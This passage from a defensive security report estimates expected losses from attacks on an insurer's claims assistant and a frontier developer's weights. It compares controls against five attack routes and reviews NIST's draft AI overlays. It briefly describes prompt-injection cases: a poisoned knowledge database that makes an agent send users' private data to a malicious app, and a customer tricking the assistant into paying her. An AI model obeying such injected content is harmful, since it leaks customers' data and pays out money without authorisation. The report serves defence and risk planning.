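An expected loss of $20 million may also mislead the developer's managers, because an insider theft in this example costs either nothing or $1 billion. Across the four routes to the weights, the developer has about a 3.5% chance of losing them in a given year, or about 30% over ten years if the annual chance stays constant. A company that couldn't survive the loss should spend more on preventing it than the expected loss alone would justify. The $1 billion also covers only the developer's own loss. If the thief used the model to attack hospitals, the table wouldn't include the hospitals' losses.

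### How far can the insurer trust these numbers?

The insurer can't check most of the chances against its own experience. If the yearly chance of an insider attack is 2%, it has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 74% if the yearly chance is 3%. Ten years without an attack would therefore barely help it tell the two rates apart, yet at 3% insiders would cost an average of $60,000 a year and overtake injected data as a source of loss.

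If the chance of each attack could be half or double the guess, stolen credentials would cost between $50,000 and $200,000 a year, injected data between $25,000 and $100,000, and insiders between $20,000 and $80,000. These three ranges overlap. Queries would cost at most $12,000 and physical attacks at most $4,000, which are both below the low end of the other three ranges. The estimate therefore supports dividing the attacks into two groups, but the exact order within each group means little.

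The routes are also linked, whereas the 41% chance of at least one successful attack in a year assumes they are independent. If the other attacks happened only in years when someone also succeeded through queries, the chance would be 30%. If no two happened in the same year, it would be about 47%. The links don't change the expected total, but it will be too high if the insurer counts one attack twice. For example, Banerjee and colleagues demonstrated an attack that altered a knowledge database so that an agent sent users' private data to a malicious application. An analyst could put the loss under injected data because of the method, or under insiders because altering the database may take an insider's permissions.

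A single control can be unusually valuable when attack routes are linked. Suppose the insurer limits how many records one account can read in an hour, and this cuts the loss from either a credential theft or an insider attack from $2 million to $500,000. The combined expected loss from the two routes would fall from $140,000 to $35,000 a year, saving $105,000, which is more than the $100,000 saved by preventing every credential theft.

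The hardest problem is that attackers can respond. The estimate treats each chance as fixed, but someone who wants a particular thing will look for the easiest remaining way to get it. If such an attacker knows the chance of success by each route and picks the best, the defender's risk is

**max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)**

Suppose a state has a 30% chance of getting the developer's weights through an insider, 10% with stolen credentials and 5% by breaking in. Cutting the chance for stolen credentials to 1% wouldn't reduce the overall risk, because the state would still recruit the insider. Cutting the chance for the insider to 8% would reduce the overall risk only to 10%, because the state would use stolen credentials instead. This is why RAND warns that strength against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

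Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in software, although their method doesn't model how attackers adapt. They assessed five public AI projects, then reassessed them assuming the strongest possible rating for a chosen set of security controls. In KServe, a program for serving models, an overall risk index fell from 198 to 184, and the number of attack techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. In another project the index fell from 324 to 266. But the worst single technique stayed as feasible as before, because it depended on controls outside the chosen set. An operator who watched only the index could miss that a determined attacker still had an opening.

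How much the weakest route matters depends on the attacker. If Marta can't trick the claims assistant, she will probably try another insurer instead of bribing Daniel. Zhipu reportedly made a similar switch, from Anthropic's Fable to an older, less protected model. The insurer's attackers mostly want money and don't care whose it is, so expected loss is a fair guide for the insurer. A state may want something from one frontier developer in particular, so that developer should worry more about its weakest route than about the average across its routes.

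### Four operators, four starting points

A business that rents its model, like the insurer, has no weights to protect. It should first make the payment code pay only the account on the customer's policy, which is cheap and would stop the attack that uses Marta's stored email. Next, it should require hardware keys for anyone who can edit the prompt or read the database, and cap the number of records each account can read. It should also find out who at the model's developer can read its customers' data, since it can't vet those people and has to rely on a contract.

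Suppose the insurer hosted a model with openly published weights. Theft of the original file would do no harm, because anyone can download it, but a stolen version trained on old claims might reproduce customers' letters. Tampering would be more urgent. The insurer would have to look after the serving software, libraries and model file that its supplier now manages, and an altered library could collect every password on the server. The insurer should lock each component to an exact version, check the model file's fingerprint, and restrict who can replace either. It should also assume that attackers have practised on their own copy of the model, and rely even less on filters that work only if nobody has studied them.

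A maker of cars or robots that updates all its machines over the network should protect the key that signs updates before it hardens the casing, and require two people to use that key. Customers have physical access to the machines they own, but tampering with one usually damages only that one, whereas whoever controls the update channel can change them all. In a hypothetical fleet of 500,000 cars, a malicious update that cost $5,000 a car to repair would cost $2.5 billion, so even a 0.1% chance of one each year gives an expected annual loss of $2.5 million. The maker should also give each machine its own secret keys, so that a thief who extracts one set can't impersonate the rest. To defend against doctored road signs, it should make sure that no single misread image can cause a dangerous manoeuvre. Expected loss in dollars is a poor guide to the priority of that work, because the harm may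 be a death.

A frontier developer has the most to gain from restricting its own staff's access to model weights, because nothing reduces the loss once somebody has copied them. It should introduce RAND's restricted interfaces early instead of waiting until it is ready for the rest of SL3. It shouldn't neglect distillation, the attack it is most likely to suffer this year, but account checks and detection can reduce that loss over time.

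### Controls that serve more than one purpose

The next table shows which common controls work against each of the five routes. "Partly" means that a control works against some versions of an attack or only limits the damage. Controls in bold help against every route.

| Control | Queries | Injected data | Stolen credentials | Insider | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Least privilege** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
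| **Logs that someone else administers** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| **Limits on tool permissions** | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Two-person approval of changes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware security keys | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed software versions | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Input filters | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Rate limits and account checks | Partly | No | No | No | No |
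| Second photo or inspection | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Disk encryption | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Locks and cameras | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. It reduces what an attacker can reach, though it does little to stop an attack from starting. If the branch server held only that branch's claims, Oskar's stolen disk would expose fewer customers.

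Limits on tool permissions are rated "partly" effective against insiders because Daniel can change them. A €2,000 daily cap on payments would hold no matter how many emails Marta sent, but Daniel could raise it in a minute. If changes to the cap required two people's approval, he would have to persuade a colleague to sign. The cap would also limit what Oskar could gain with doctored car doors, but it wouldn't protect against theft of the disk.

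Logs help against every route, but mainly after the attack has begun. A passive device on a server's memory bus might leave nothing to record, so logs are a poor substitute for the measures in the other two bold rows. An insurer that could afford only one of the three this year should probably choose the tool limits, since a few lines of code would provide most of the benefit.

### What NIST has drafted so far

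US government guidance broadly supports the table, but the guidance is unfinished. NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and in January it published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026). The outline's two examples are software that forecasts when machines will need repair and software that screens job applicants' CVs. The CV screening resembles the insurer's photo estimates because strangers supply the input to both.

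Least privilege has one of the fuller entries in NIST's outline. NIST applies it to services and AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving each program its own identity so that no two share an account. The proposed controls also include event logging, log review, restrictions on who can change a system, input checks, output filters, and records of where components came from. The outline covers limits on an agent's tools only indirectly, through least privilege.

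The outline has no entries for staff vetting or login, and its physical controls cover voltage and environmental alarms, neither of which would keep Oskar out of the cupboard. This gap is smaller than it seems, because NIST assumes that an organisation has already adopted its general set of controls for systems of moderate importance, and it lists the outline's selection as incomplete. But an operator who used the outline alone would be much better prepared for Marta than for Daniel or Oskar.

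NIST's suggestion to check incoming data for system commands, much as software identifies SQL injection, would be risky for the claims assistant. The check can work for a model that expects sensor readings. But David C's objection to the SQL comparison applies to any language model, and the insurer could follow NIST's suggestion exactly and still pay Marta.

In January, NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. Slides from NIST's May workshop, *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), schedule the planned work for 2026 to early 2027. On 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST had renamed the project that day because an executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

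NIST is also developing a broader document, the Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. National Law Review reports that a preliminary draft came out in December 2025. The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

The insurer most needs the volume on agents, because its claims assistant searches records and pays people without human approval. That volume is planned for last, after those on predictive AI, generative AI and controls for developers, in that order.
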